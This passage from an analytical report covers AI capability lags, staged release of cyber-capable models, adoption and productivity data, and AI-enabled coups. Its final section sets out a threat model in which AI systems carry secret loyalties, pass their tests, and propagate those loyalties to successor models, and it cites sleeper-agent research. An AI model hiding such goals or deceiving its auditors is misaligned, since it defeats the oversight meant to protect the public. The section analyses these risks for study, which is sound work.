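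### Whether the lag has shrunk as progress sped up

A constant lag puts followers at a greater disadvantage as progress speeds up, so it matters whether the lag has been shrinking. Comparing figures from different testers is a poor way to judge this because their tests differ, so the table groups figures by tester. It includes two later assessments, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) and AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

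| Measured by | Field | Open-weight models from | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3.5 |
| Epoch AI | General | January to May 2026 | 4 |
| CAISI | General | April 2026 | 8 |
| CAISI | General | June 2026 | 6 |
| AISI | Cybersecurity | January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 |
| AISI | Cybersecurity | April to June 2026 | 4 to 7 |
| AISI | Cybersecurity | October 2026 | 4 to 5 |

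In cybersecurity, the lag shortened between 2025 and 2026, and AISI judges that it has "broadly held" since. CAISI's figure fell from eight months to six, but each figure comes from a single model, so the drop may only mean that GLM-5.2 was unusually good. Epoch AI's figures barely changed. The comparison of 17 benchmarks found that the gap was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and grew afterwards.

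Followers catch up faster than they did when GPT-4 was in the lead. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that no model has held first place on the organization's index for longer than GPT-4 did. Open-weight developers took 14 months to match GPT-4, far longer than any recent average lag. But most of that improvement came before 2025. Progress at the frontier has sped up since then, and outside cybersecurity there is little sign that the lag has shortened correspondingly.

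All of these measurements come from a period when followers could buy access to the leader's models, hire its staff and add chips every year. During a takeoff, a leader might stop selling its best model and do most of its research with AI systems instead of staff whom rivals could hire. Followers would also have capable AI to help them catch up, but nobody has observed which of these effects is stronger.

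A takeoff would also be slow to show up in the lag in months, for example if the leader's progress suddenly tripled in speed while a follower four months behind continued at its old pace.

| Months since the speed-up | Lag in months, as usually measured | Progress the follower must make up, in months at the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 4 | 4 | 12 |
| 10 | 8 | 24 |

For the first four months, the follower is still passing through levels that the leader reached before the speed-up, so the measured lag does not change. By the time the lag starts to rise, the follower has a year of work to make up instead of four months. The measured gap in points would widen from the first day if the leader released its models or published their scores. Fable 5.2's jump in November could mean that the gap is starting to widen in this way, or Fable 5.2 could simply be a good model. The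 lags measured in 2026 are compatible with both explanations.

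## Which fields advanced AI reaches first and who gets access

A developer can be slightly ahead overall but much further ahead in one field. By late 2026, AI could break into a well-protected simulated company network without help, yet it still failed most ordinary freelance projects. The leading developers had also stopped giving every customer the same abilities, so a model's release date no longer showed who could use which of its abilities.

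### Why quickly checkable digital work comes first

AI improves fastest at work that a computer can check quickly and cheaply. Developers train models on such work, as described earlier, and users can then have the model try a task repeatedly and keep only an answer that passes the check.

If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

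1 − (1 − p)^n

If a model has a 2 per cent chance of solving a problem on each attempt, 100 attempts give it an 87 per cent chance of at least one correct answer. Without a reliable way to check the answers, the user has to pick one, and a random pick is still right only 2 per cent of the time. The real gain is smaller because models tend to repeat their mistakes. Still, a computer can run 100 attempts overnight, while 100 attempts at a new engine part require making and testing 100 parts.

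Some codebreaking results are much easier to check than others. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that a complete attack on a cipher is very easy to verify, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the keys. It is harder to verify a claim that an attack has been made somewhat faster. A proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, can help, but human experts often still have to confirm that the theorem matches the intended claim.

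Programming includes both kinds of work. Google reports that its Gemini 4 Carbon model scored 88.2 per cent on a test of finding real software vulnerabilities (Constantin, *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first*, 2026). The same model scored 51 per cent on FrontierCode (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026), which grades code by whether a project's maintainers would accept it, and that depends partly on judgement. The two tests may also differ in difficulty, so this comparison is only suggestive.

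### Progress by field

The next table compares six fields. The mathematics, software and robotics entries come from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

| Field | How people check a result | Evidence from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | A program checks a formal proof | Claude Fable 5.2 put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into checkable form in 30 hours |
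| Software | Automatic tests, then a maintainer's judgement | Fable 5.2 helped engineers finish software migrations that were otherwise infeasible |
| Cybersecurity | The attempt gains access or fails | GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the UK's hardest simulated network in all 12 runs |
| Visual and spatial reasoning | Comparison with a known answer | Scores on a furniture-assembly test rose from 28 to 80 per cent in ten months |
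| General freelance work | A person compares it with a professional's work | The best score rose from 2.5 per cent in October 2025 to 41.3 per cent in November 2026 |
| Physical work | Somebody has to build or move something | "Substantial progress" on robotics tests |

The cybersecurity result comes from the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The institute then built harder simulations in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and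 cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. An alert company might well have stopped them, so the result is better evidence of how quickly the models' hacking ability improved between April and December than of what they could do against a defended network. Britain's cyber agency responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now, as Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

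The freelance scores come from the Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025. AI agents attempt real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, and the score is the share of projects on which people judge the AI's work at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5 per cent. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Fable 5.2 and about 21 per cent each for its own Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

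A client using Fable 5.2 would still have to find and redo more than half the work. But the odds of success rose 27-fold in 13 months, from about 1:39 to 0.7:1, or about 29 per cent a month. On Epoch AI's furniture test, which uses 60 photographs from three builds, the odds rose about tenfold in ten months, or 26 per cent a month. The tests are too different for the small gap between those rates to be meaningful. AI started from a much lower level on general freelance work, but there is no sign that it is improving more slowly there.

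Powerful AI has appeared in a few fields first, though the delay before it reaches other digital work looks more like a year or two than a decade. Physical work is harder to judge because there is little evidence. Anthropic says its new models designed three working electronic devices from scratch, but design is digital work, and mass-producing the devices still requires a factory.

Erdil and Barnett expected AI to disrupt ordinary jobs before it transformed science. In 2026, AI's abilities arrived in closer to the opposite order. Their forecast could still prove right, because it was about where companies would use AI and earn money from it. But if AI becomes capable of hacking before it can do most office work, governments may have to deal with a dangerous capability before they see the mass job disruption they were supposed to treat as a warning.

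### From internal use to open weights

A new ability usually reaches people in stages, and each stage gives them different powers.

| Stage | Who has access | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The developer's staff | Retrain the model, remove its safeguards and run as many copies as the company's chips allow |
| Government briefing | Officials, who may also test the model | Prepare defences or restrict the release |
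| Selected partners | Organisations that the developer chooses | Use abilities that the public version blocks |
| Vetted applicants | Organisations that pass a check | Use the same abilities for approved purposes |
| Paying public | Customers in general | Use the model with its safeguards on |
| Open weights | Anyone with suitable hardware | Alter the model, remove its safeguards and keep it permanently |

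Developers can skip or reorder stages, and they can withdraw access at any stage before the last, so even a partner with the same system has less power than the developer.

One model can also be at two stages at once. Anthropic's Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, and Mythos lifts some of them for approved users. OpenAI took a similar approach in September, when it said its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold. It planned a broad release but kept the strongest cyber capabilities for trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

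### Claude Mythos

The table shows who could use Mythos Preview and its successors in 2026.

| Date | Who had access |
|---|---|
| Late February | Anthropic's staff |
| 7 April | Selected organisations (Mythos Preview) |
| 9 June | The public (Fable 5), and a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers (Mythos 5) |
| 12 June | No customers (Fable 5 and Mythos 5) |
| Late June | More than 100 US companies and federal agencies (Mythos 5) |
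| 30 June | The public again (Fable 5) |
| 9 November | The public (Fable 5.2), and approved organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research (Mythos 5.2) |

In the spring, the early holders could use the AI to find flaws in software that people had believed secure and turn them into working attacks. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that members of Project Glasswing, the company's programme for defenders, used the models to secure critically important software. Anthropic's own researchers used Mythos Preview to significantly weaken HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and to find a new attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither result affected any system in use, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026).

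The public got a model of this class, Fable 5, nine weeks after the April announcement and 15 weeks after Anthropic's staff first had one. Fable 5 was also a slightly different product, because Anthropic's software passed questions about certain sensitive subjects to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions, so most customers would seldom notice, but a security researcher might encounter it often.

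In November, seven months after the preview, users still needed approval for the cyber abilities. But for at most about four months, Anthropic and its partners were the only ones with an AI that could build complete attacks. That period ended when Z.ai announced its open-weight GLM-5.3. After that, the restrictions mainly affected people who wanted Anthropic's better version.

The US government also changed who had access when, on 12 June, it ordered Anthropic to stop any foreign national from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. According to a company statement quoted by Willison (2026), the order covered foreigners inside the United States and "foreign national Anthropic employees". To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order an escalation in the use of export controls and advised AI companies to consider checking their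 users' nationality (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*).

Officials feared that hostile users could bypass Fable's safeguards. They restored Mythos 5 to American companies and agencies first, then relaxed the controls on Fable 5 at the end of the month. According to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026), Anthropic said it would let federal authorities test its frontier models before release. The government gained this regular early access without building a competing model, by showing that it could stop sales.

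### Gemini 4 Carbon

Google gave Gemini 4 Carbon to a small group of cyber defenders on 28 October. They received it through the company's Fairwind Program while Google continued testing its safeguards, according to Free Press Journal's *Google Unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, Claims Strong Cybersecurity Benchmarks*. Thirteen days later, Google opened it to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers, as Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*.

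The defenders gained a better tool for finding and repairing flaws. Google said Carbon led three outside cybersecurity tests and was more than twice as successful at writing secure code as Google's previous model, Gemini 4 Argon. Google's Chrome team found Carbon over ten times better at writing high-quality patches than an unnamed large frontier model from another company. Google made these comparisons itself, and it ran the outside tests without safeguards, so the public version might do worse.

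Carbon's early users had almost no advantage in general ability. Artificial Analysis scored Carbon at 59 on its index, Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and GPT-6 Astra at 57. Carbon was three points behind Opus 5.5 as a coding agent. Thirteen days of early access would let a security team find and fix some bugs sooner, but would hardly change anyone's position in the industry. Anthropic also released Fable 5.2 the day before Carbon reached the public.

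Google had Carbon for longer than anyone else. Before outside defenders received the model, Google's engineers had already watched it work for days at a time on large programming projects. The 13 days between the defenders' access and the public's therefore exclude the period when only Google could use the model.

### The cryptographic weaknesses

On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their researchers found them in "recent months" while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so affected systems will probably need different algorithms, not just a software update. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said the findings did not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum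 computers and use different mathematics.

The companies told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that the United States briefed Britain's cyber agency, which confirmed that the discovery was valid and concerned algorithms currently in use. The public learned of the discoveries on 2 December, when three US agencies announced them and said they saw no immediate and widespread threat. The same day, one of the three, the National Security Agency, issued its own statement calling them "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the conflicting messages unsettled markets and that officials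 and the companies then coordinated their statements.

Someone with a practical attack on widely used cryptography might be able to read other people's messages or forge their digital signatures. Nobody outside the small group that knows the details can tell how close these discoveries are to a practical attack. The companies say there is no immediate threat, which suggests that the attacks are incomplete or would take a lot of resources to carry out.

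Even without a usable attack, the early holders know which systems to replace first. Anthropic and OpenAI have moved up their own switch to post-quantum cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027, and their critical systems will finish sooner. A bank that doesn't know which algorithms are weak has to follow general advice and may replace the wrong systems first. The knowledge could also be worth money. Bitcoin signatures rely on elliptic-curve mathematics, and the companies did not say whether their findings affect it. The Rupture Brief reports that bitcoin rose briefly after the announcement and then lost the gain, so anyone who knew the answer could have traded against people who were guessing.

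This secret could spread more easily than access to a model, because one employee could reveal the important part in a conversation. Others are also likely to be able to find such weaknesses without a leak, since two companies have already done so independently. If competitors are about six to seven months behind, as open-weight models are in cybersecurity generally, some could make similar discoveries by the middle of 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to have only just finished protecting themselves by then, and many other organisations will take longer. If the weaknesses affect encryption as well as signatures, new protections won't help messages that spies have already copied and stored.

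### Time for defenders and power for a few

Restricted release gives defenders a chance to find and repair flaws before attackers have the same AI. In August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI say finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. They cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

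The extra time helps only if repairs reach users before attackers get comparable AI. Carbon's thirteen-day restricted period was too short for many organisations to install an update, so it probably did little for anyone outside the programme. The four months between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 were more useful. Replacing cryptography takes years, so even a long head start may not be enough.

Repairs can also help attackers by revealing the flaws they fix. In October, Epoch AI showed that GLM-5.3 could work out attacks on the Firefox browser from security fixes that Mozilla's developers had published but not yet sent to users. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 per release. If early access lets defenders produce many more fixes, they also have to deliver them faster. Large technology companies can probably do this, but hospitals and water treatment plants, which the August letter's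 signatories expect attackers to target, will often find it harder.

The objection to restricted release is that a model good enough to repair a company's software can usually find flaws in someone else's, so whoever chooses the early users decides who gets a potential weapon as well as who gets protection. So far, company executives and US officials have made that choice. When the government began to lift its controls in June, it gave Mythos 5 to American organisations first. Anthropic is also working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on common standards for judging how serious a safeguard failure is, so large companies that sell or use these models will help write the rules for them.

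An immediate open release of Mythos Preview would probably have been worse, because attackers everywhere could have used it in April, while most of the flaws it could find were still unrepaired. That is a good reason to delay a release, but it doesn't justify any particular choice of who gets early access. A developer could admit foreign hospitals and independent researchers sooner without publishing the model. The choice matters most when the restricted period is long, because the few people with access then have time to use the ability. By that measure, the withheld cryptographic findings deserve much closer outside scrutiny than Carbon did.

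### Which early lead gives the most leverage

A company that is first in freelance work can make a lot of money, but its customers can refuse the price or wait a few months for a competitor. A lead in mathematics usually brings prestige but very little power over anyone, except when other people rely on the mathematics for security, as the December findings show. A lead in cybersecurity, by contrast, can be used against people who never agreed to deal with the leader and who may not even know that anything has happened.

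But this leverage can disappear overnight, because using an attack may reveal it and a repair can make it useless. The leader also has to find weaknesses in the particular systems it cares about, some of which may belong to a competitor whose AI is nearly as good. This kind of lead is most valuable for quick actions, such as stealing a rival's model or disrupting its data centres.

Being first to automate AI research gives less immediate control over others than being first to automate hacking, because a better training method can't be used to coerce anyone. But the gains can carry over into hacking, office work and every other field that AI reaches. If research then speeds itself up, the lead can grow in all of these fields at once, whereas a collection of software flaws loses value as the flaws are patched. If research doesn't speed itself up, competitors will probably copy the better methods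 within months, and an early lead in research would be worth little more than an early lead in selling software.

The two leads are most dangerous together. A developer could use superior research to build a better hacking model, then use that model to keep competitors out of its own systems or to slow theirs down. This combination is quite plausible because the same companies are at or near the front in both fields. It is less likely to favour one company while several are so close together. The December announcement is some evidence that they are close, since the second company to find cryptographic weaknesses did so within months of the first.

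## How fast AI use spreads through economies and countries

Only a few companies build the best AI, but their income depends on how quickly everyone else adopts it. Economists have found that people usually took decades to adopt earlier technologies.

### Electric motors and the average delay

In 1900, electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories, and they took roughly two more decades to supply half. The economic historian Paul David explained the delay in a 1990 article. He was trying to work out why massive investment in computers had brought so little gain in productivity, according to AcaWiki's *The dynamo and the computer*.

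A nineteenth-century factory ran its machines from one steam engine, through long overhead shafts and belts. Many owners first replaced the engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts. The bigger gains came when each machine had its own motor, because owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put up lighter single-storey buildings and stop one machine without stopping the rest. But this usually required a new factory, and owners whose old factories still made money had good reason to wait.

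Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, measured the delay across countries, using data on 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. The average country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, though newer technologies spread faster than old ones. Their method assumes that use of a technology follows much the same curve everywhere. In simplified form,

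y(t) = v + f(t − d)

where y is how much a country uses the technology in year t (on a logarithmic scale) and f is the common curve. A country that adopts late has a larger d, which shifts its curve to the right. The term v moves the whole curve up or down.

*If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) treats v as a measure of how intensively a country uses a technology after it arrives. *How do new technologies diffuse* applied the same approach to 31 technologies, including newer digital ones, and found an average delay of 41 years. Once the technologies arrived, developing economies used them only about half as intensively as advanced economies did. For example, electricity reached Uruguay long before 1990, but in 1990 the country used it about as intensively as the United States had in 1949.

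These averages are a poor forecast of how fast chatbots will spread, because chatbots need only a phone and an internet connection, which billions of people already have. The averages are more relevant to changes that require a firm to rebuild something.

### How many people use AI

Microsoft estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in a given period. It starts with anonymous data from its own software and adjusts for other devices, internet access and population. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) gives the first two columns below. The last column comes from two news reports on the next edition, one in Thai by InfoQuest (2026) and one in Chinese by IT之家, *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

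| Share of working-age people using AI | Second half of 2025 | January to March 2026 | April to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 64.0% | 70.1% | 73.3% |
| Singapore | 60.9% | 63.4% | 64.3% |
| South Korea | 30.7% | 37.1% | 40.6% |
| United States | 28.3% | 31.3% | 33.0% |
| Global North | 24.7% | 27.5% | 28.8% |
| Global South | 14.1% | 15.4% | 16.2% |
| World | 16.3% | 17.8% | 18.8% |

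About 5.3 billion people are of working age, so 18.8 per cent is roughly a billion users. The true number could be quite different. *Will AI Investments Pay Off?* (Wells, 2026) cites a Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis survey in which 55 per cent of people in the United States said in August 2025 that they used AI, almost twice Microsoft's figure for the country at about the same time.

The United States has most of the leading developers but ranks only 21st in use. China's use is harder to estimate because Microsoft has limited coverage of parts of the country, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026). Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Is Surging, but Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026) cites an earlier Microsoft estimate that put use at 15.4 per cent in China and 26.3 per cent in the United States. These numbers may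 therefore be an unreliable basis for applying Ding's theory to the two countries.

Better models can speed up adoption. Microsoft reports that ChatGPT use surged in South Korea after OpenAI released GPT-5, which was much better at Korean. Models had also become much better at Japanese, and in early 2026 the share of people in Japan using AI rose more than three times as fast as the world average.

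The gap between North and South, which Microsoft describes as widening, grew from 10.6 to 12.6 percentage points. But the share in the North was about 1.8 times the share in the South in both periods, so use is growing at nearly the same percentage rate in each. If use in the South keeps growing as it has since early 2025, it will reach the North's present level in three to five years, depending on whether it grows by the same number of percentage points each year or at the same percentage rate. That is far shorter than the historical delays, although these figures measure only whether people use AI at all.

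Much of the gap comes from skills and connections that people need before they can use AI. Microsoft puts the share of people with basic digital skills at 70 per cent in the North and 48 per cent in the South. If all AI users have those skills, about 39 per cent of people with them use AI in the North and about 32 per cent in the South. Raising digital skills in the South to the North's level, with nothing else changed, would close more than half of the gap.

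### How many firms use AI

Surveys of businesses disagree even more than surveys of people. In the US Census Bureau's survey, about 18 per cent of firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025, according to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy* (2026), a Federal Reserve note. More than 20 per cent expected to use it in the first half of 2026, according to Gowder's summary of the note. But in a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, described in American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence*, 69 per cent of businesses reported using AI.

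Part of the difference probably comes from what the surveys count. The Census Bureau asks about AI use in the previous two weeks, and its headline figure counts a small shop the same as a national chain. Larger firms are generally more likely to use AI. Suppose 90 per cent of firms are small, and 15 per cent of small firms and 45 per cent of large ones use AI. Then only 18 per cent of all firms use it, but if the large firms employ four-fifths of workers, 39 per cent of workers have an employer that uses it.

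AI use also varies by occupation and industry. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) notes that people use Anthropic's Claude mostly for software development, technical writing and analysis. In the Census survey, adoption is highest in the information industry and in professional and technical services.

### Trying AI, using it daily and reorganising around it

Many surveys count a firm as an AI user if one employee asks a chatbot to edit an email. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) finds that adoption is growing rapidly but that most American firms use AI lightly or not at all. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed American executives for *AI, Productivity, and Work* and described adoption as widespread but shallow.

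Daily use of Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, is growing quickly. *Microsoft Sees Enterprise AI Adoption Accelerate as Copilot Usage Grows* (PYMNTS, October 2026) reported that the number of daily users had grown more than fivefold. Outsiders can't see the starting number, so most people with access to Copilot may still not use it on a normal day.

Respondents to the survey for Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) said AI could do a larger share of their work than records of Claude use in their occupations suggest. More than 35 per cent expected it to be able to do most of their work within a year. The respondents already used Claude and chose to answer, so they are probably more enthusiastic about AI than the average worker. Still, their answers suggest that people often don't yet use AI for everything they think it can do.

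Programming has gone furthest in reorganising work around AI, as factories did around electricity when they gave each machine its own motor. According to Microsoft, AI agents were involved in 83,000 pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) on GitHub in May 2025 and 2.3 million in March 2026, doubling about every two months. Uploads of code changes by people and AI together rose 78 per cent in a year. US employment of software developers still grew by 8.5 per cent in 2025, perhaps because cheaper software leads customers to order more of it. These figures don't measure how much of the new code is useful.

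### What the output figures show

Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who once chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers, estimates in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) that Americans are spending about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 per cent of GDP, on data centres and the equipment inside them. He used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to work out how different GDP would be without the AI boom.

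His simulation covers only spending above its earlier trend, which reached 1.3 per cent of GDP by the third quarter of 2026. He assumes that 75 per cent of it went on imports, which add nothing to American output. That leaves

1.3 × 0.25 ≈ 0.3 per cent of GDP

and the full simulation, which also allows for the Federal Reserve's response, gives about the same figure. Adding the stock market boom, which makes shareholders richer and more willing to spend, raises the total to 0.6 per cent. If both booms ended, growth would fall by about half a percentage point in the following year, which the model does not treat as a recession.

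These estimates leave out any benefit from using AI. Furman thinks AI has begun to raise productivity slightly but calls the signs "debatable and not large". In July he guessed that it had added about half a percentage point in total to American output per hour since 2019, according to *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (冯, 2026) in the Chinese outlet Yicai. Output per hour grew by about 2.1 per cent a year over that period, or roughly 14 per cent altogether, so AI would account for about a thirtieth of the growth.

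Others see more evidence that AI is raising productivity. *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reports a Stanford expert's view that productivity growth doubled in 2025 as the economy began to benefit from its investment in AI. The economist Alex Imas changed his mind, writing in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* in March 2026 that newly revised figures were showing signs of gains from AI.

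There are two reasons to doubt that AI caused most of the improvement. Carollo and colleagues find that productivity growth mostly picked up before generative AI spread. The improvement also nearly vanishes in a stricter measure, total factor productivity adjusted for how hard firms work their existing staff and equipment. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* reports that this measure grew by 0.07 per cent in the year to March 2026, while output per hour grew by about 2.5 per cent. The stricter measure could miss some of AI's effect because it counts part of the gain from AI equipment as a result of investment, but an effect large enough to transform the economy would probably still show up.

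The total effect is small even though experiments regularly find that AI makes people faster at particular tasks. If AI halves the time for a task that takes up a fifth of somebody's job, it saves at most a tenth of that person's time, and the firm gains nothing if the work then waits for a manager's approval. Soto and colleagues also compared industries by how much of their work AI can do. Productivity grew faster in the most exposed industries, but it had already been doing so for years.

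An average can also hide large differences between firms. In the Yicai report, Furman divides firms into three groups. Some are temporarily less productive because they have hired people to work out how to use AI but have not yet seen results. Most have not used AI on a large scale. Perhaps 10 per cent have learned how to use it and become much more productive. If that 10 per cent of firms became 20 per cent more productive, another 15 per cent became 5 per cent less productive and the rest stayed the same, the average gain would be only 1.25 per cent, assuming all firms were the same size.

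Furman expects the first two groups to catch up and productivity growth to rise from about 1.5 to 2.5 per cent a year. Some people in Silicon Valley hope for 10 per cent. At 2.5 per cent, output per hour doubles in 28 years, which would be a very slow impact takeoff even if AI itself improved rapidly.

### Many users and a few providers

The number of people using AI is a poor measure of who has power. A billion people can use some form of AI, but only approved organisations can use all the abilities of Mythos 5.2, and only Anthropic's staff can use what the company has not released. The restricted abilities matter most when one actor wants to break into another's systems, and a defender with a weaker model may be unable to stop the attack.

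Most users also depend on models that someone else controls. Carollo and colleagues cite March 2026 polling in which fewer than 6 per cent of American consumers who used AI used an open model. Among businesses covered by data from Ramp, a corporate spending company, fewer than 6 per cent used platforms associated with such models. This may be changing, because open models have become much more widely used on marketplaces that serve the heaviest users.

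A provider's hold over its customers depends on how deeply they have adopted its AI. Someone who uses a chatbot for recipes can switch to another in a minute, but a firm that has connected an AI agent to its records, retrained its staff and stopped hiring for the old jobs may need months, even if an equally good model is available. So the shallow adoption of 2026 limits the providers' leverage as well as their customers' gains. If firms reorganise around AI, they will be more productive but also more exposed to a price rise or a sudden loss of access, such as the one in June when Anthropic shut off Fable 5.

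### Early adopters and the leader's income

Slow adoption gives the quickest adopters time to get ahead. A firm whose productivity grows five percentage points a year faster than its competitors' will be about 28 per cent ahead after five years, enough to win a lot of business. An AI developer can gain an even larger lead, because it uses its newest model before anyone else and can run its own research on any chips that customers don't need.

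But slow adoption leaves AI companies with less income to spend on chips. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* (2026) describes a projection by the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh that the AI build-out will cost $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, or about $1.3 trillion a year. If each of today's billion users paid $20 a month, the total would be $240 billion a year, less than a fifth of the annual cost. The rest would have to come from investors, the companies' other businesses or firms that pay for AI to do a large amount of work. Without that money, the loop from income to hardware in RAND's model would be much weaker.

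Some companies could wait longer than others for AI adoption to grow. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Microsoft's Cloud Growth, Cash Flow Offer Respite from AI Spending Fears* (2026) reports that Microsoft's cash flow was much better than expected in October, while rising costs were pushing some of its rivals to raise more money from investors. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had reported in July spending more cash than it took in. If adoption disappointed for several years, a developer with the best model but no other business might have to sell itself, or most of its computing capacity, to a richer company. Power would then go to whoever had cash and chips, as the scarce-inputs view predicts.

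The following evidence would help show which effect is stronger.

| What to measure | Early adopters are getting away | Slow adoption is holding the leader back |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity of early and late adopters | The gap keeps growing after the late firms adopt AI | The gap closes within a few years |
| Developers' revenue and their spending on chips | Revenue keeps pace with spending | Investors cover more of the cost each year, then orders for chips fall |
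| How developers use their chips | Research gets a growing share | Paying customers get a growing share because the company needs the money |

Both columns can be true, but of different actors. For example, banks that adopt AI early could pull ahead of other banks while the AI companies that supply them run short of money. The last row matters most for power over AI itself, and companies publish less about it than about the other rows.

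US states that were slower to adopt AI appear to be catching up. In January 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude use per person would be equal across the states in two to five years if recent trends continued. But use still differs greatly between countries, largely in line with their incomes. Soto and colleagues suggest watching whether productivity starts to grow faster in the industries most exposed to AI than in others, which it had not clearly done by mid-2026. AI companies' revenue has grown several-fold a year, so slow adoption has not yet stopped the leading developers from expanding. However, they are spending on the assumption that their customers will soon use AI much more than they do now.

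## Whether a small group could turn a capability lead into power

A company can be far ahead in AI and still depend on governments, suppliers and its own staff. To rule a country, a small group would also need soldiers, officials and workers to obey it, unless it could do without them. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could make that possible. They mean AI that surpasses top human experts at designing weapons, planning, persuading and hacking, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. They think company executives, heads of state and military officials are most likely to attempt a coup with it.

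### The argument for AI-enabled coups

Even a dictator needs soldiers to fire, officials to carry out orders and workers to keep the power stations running, and any of them can refuse. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. Their coup collapsed within three days, partly because special forces would not storm the Russian parliament. If AI and robots did these jobs and obeyed one person, that person could rule without anyone else's consent, and strikes would not work.

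A leader might get obedient AI without secrecy. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army under pressure from a foreign rival hurriedly buys robot soldiers. Their makers train them to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which takes priority when they conflict.

Secrecy matters more for someone outside the chain of command. An AI system with a secret loyalty would pass its tests and do its job while working for somebody else. The three authors think the head of an AI company is the person most likely to create one. Once AI had replaced the company's engineers, the chief executive could order it to make the next model secretly loyal to him or her, and each model could build the same loyalty into its successor. An army might later test its new weapons thoroughly and still miss the secret loyalty, because the AI that designed them was already disloyal.

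Researchers have built "sleeper agents", models that hide their real goal until they can act on it. In 2025, such deception was still basic and easy to detect, and creating it took so much technical work that colleagues would probably have noticed. Detection methods may improve as quickly as ways of hiding it. But auditors would be at a serious disadvantage if the company had much better AI than they did or refused to show them its training data.

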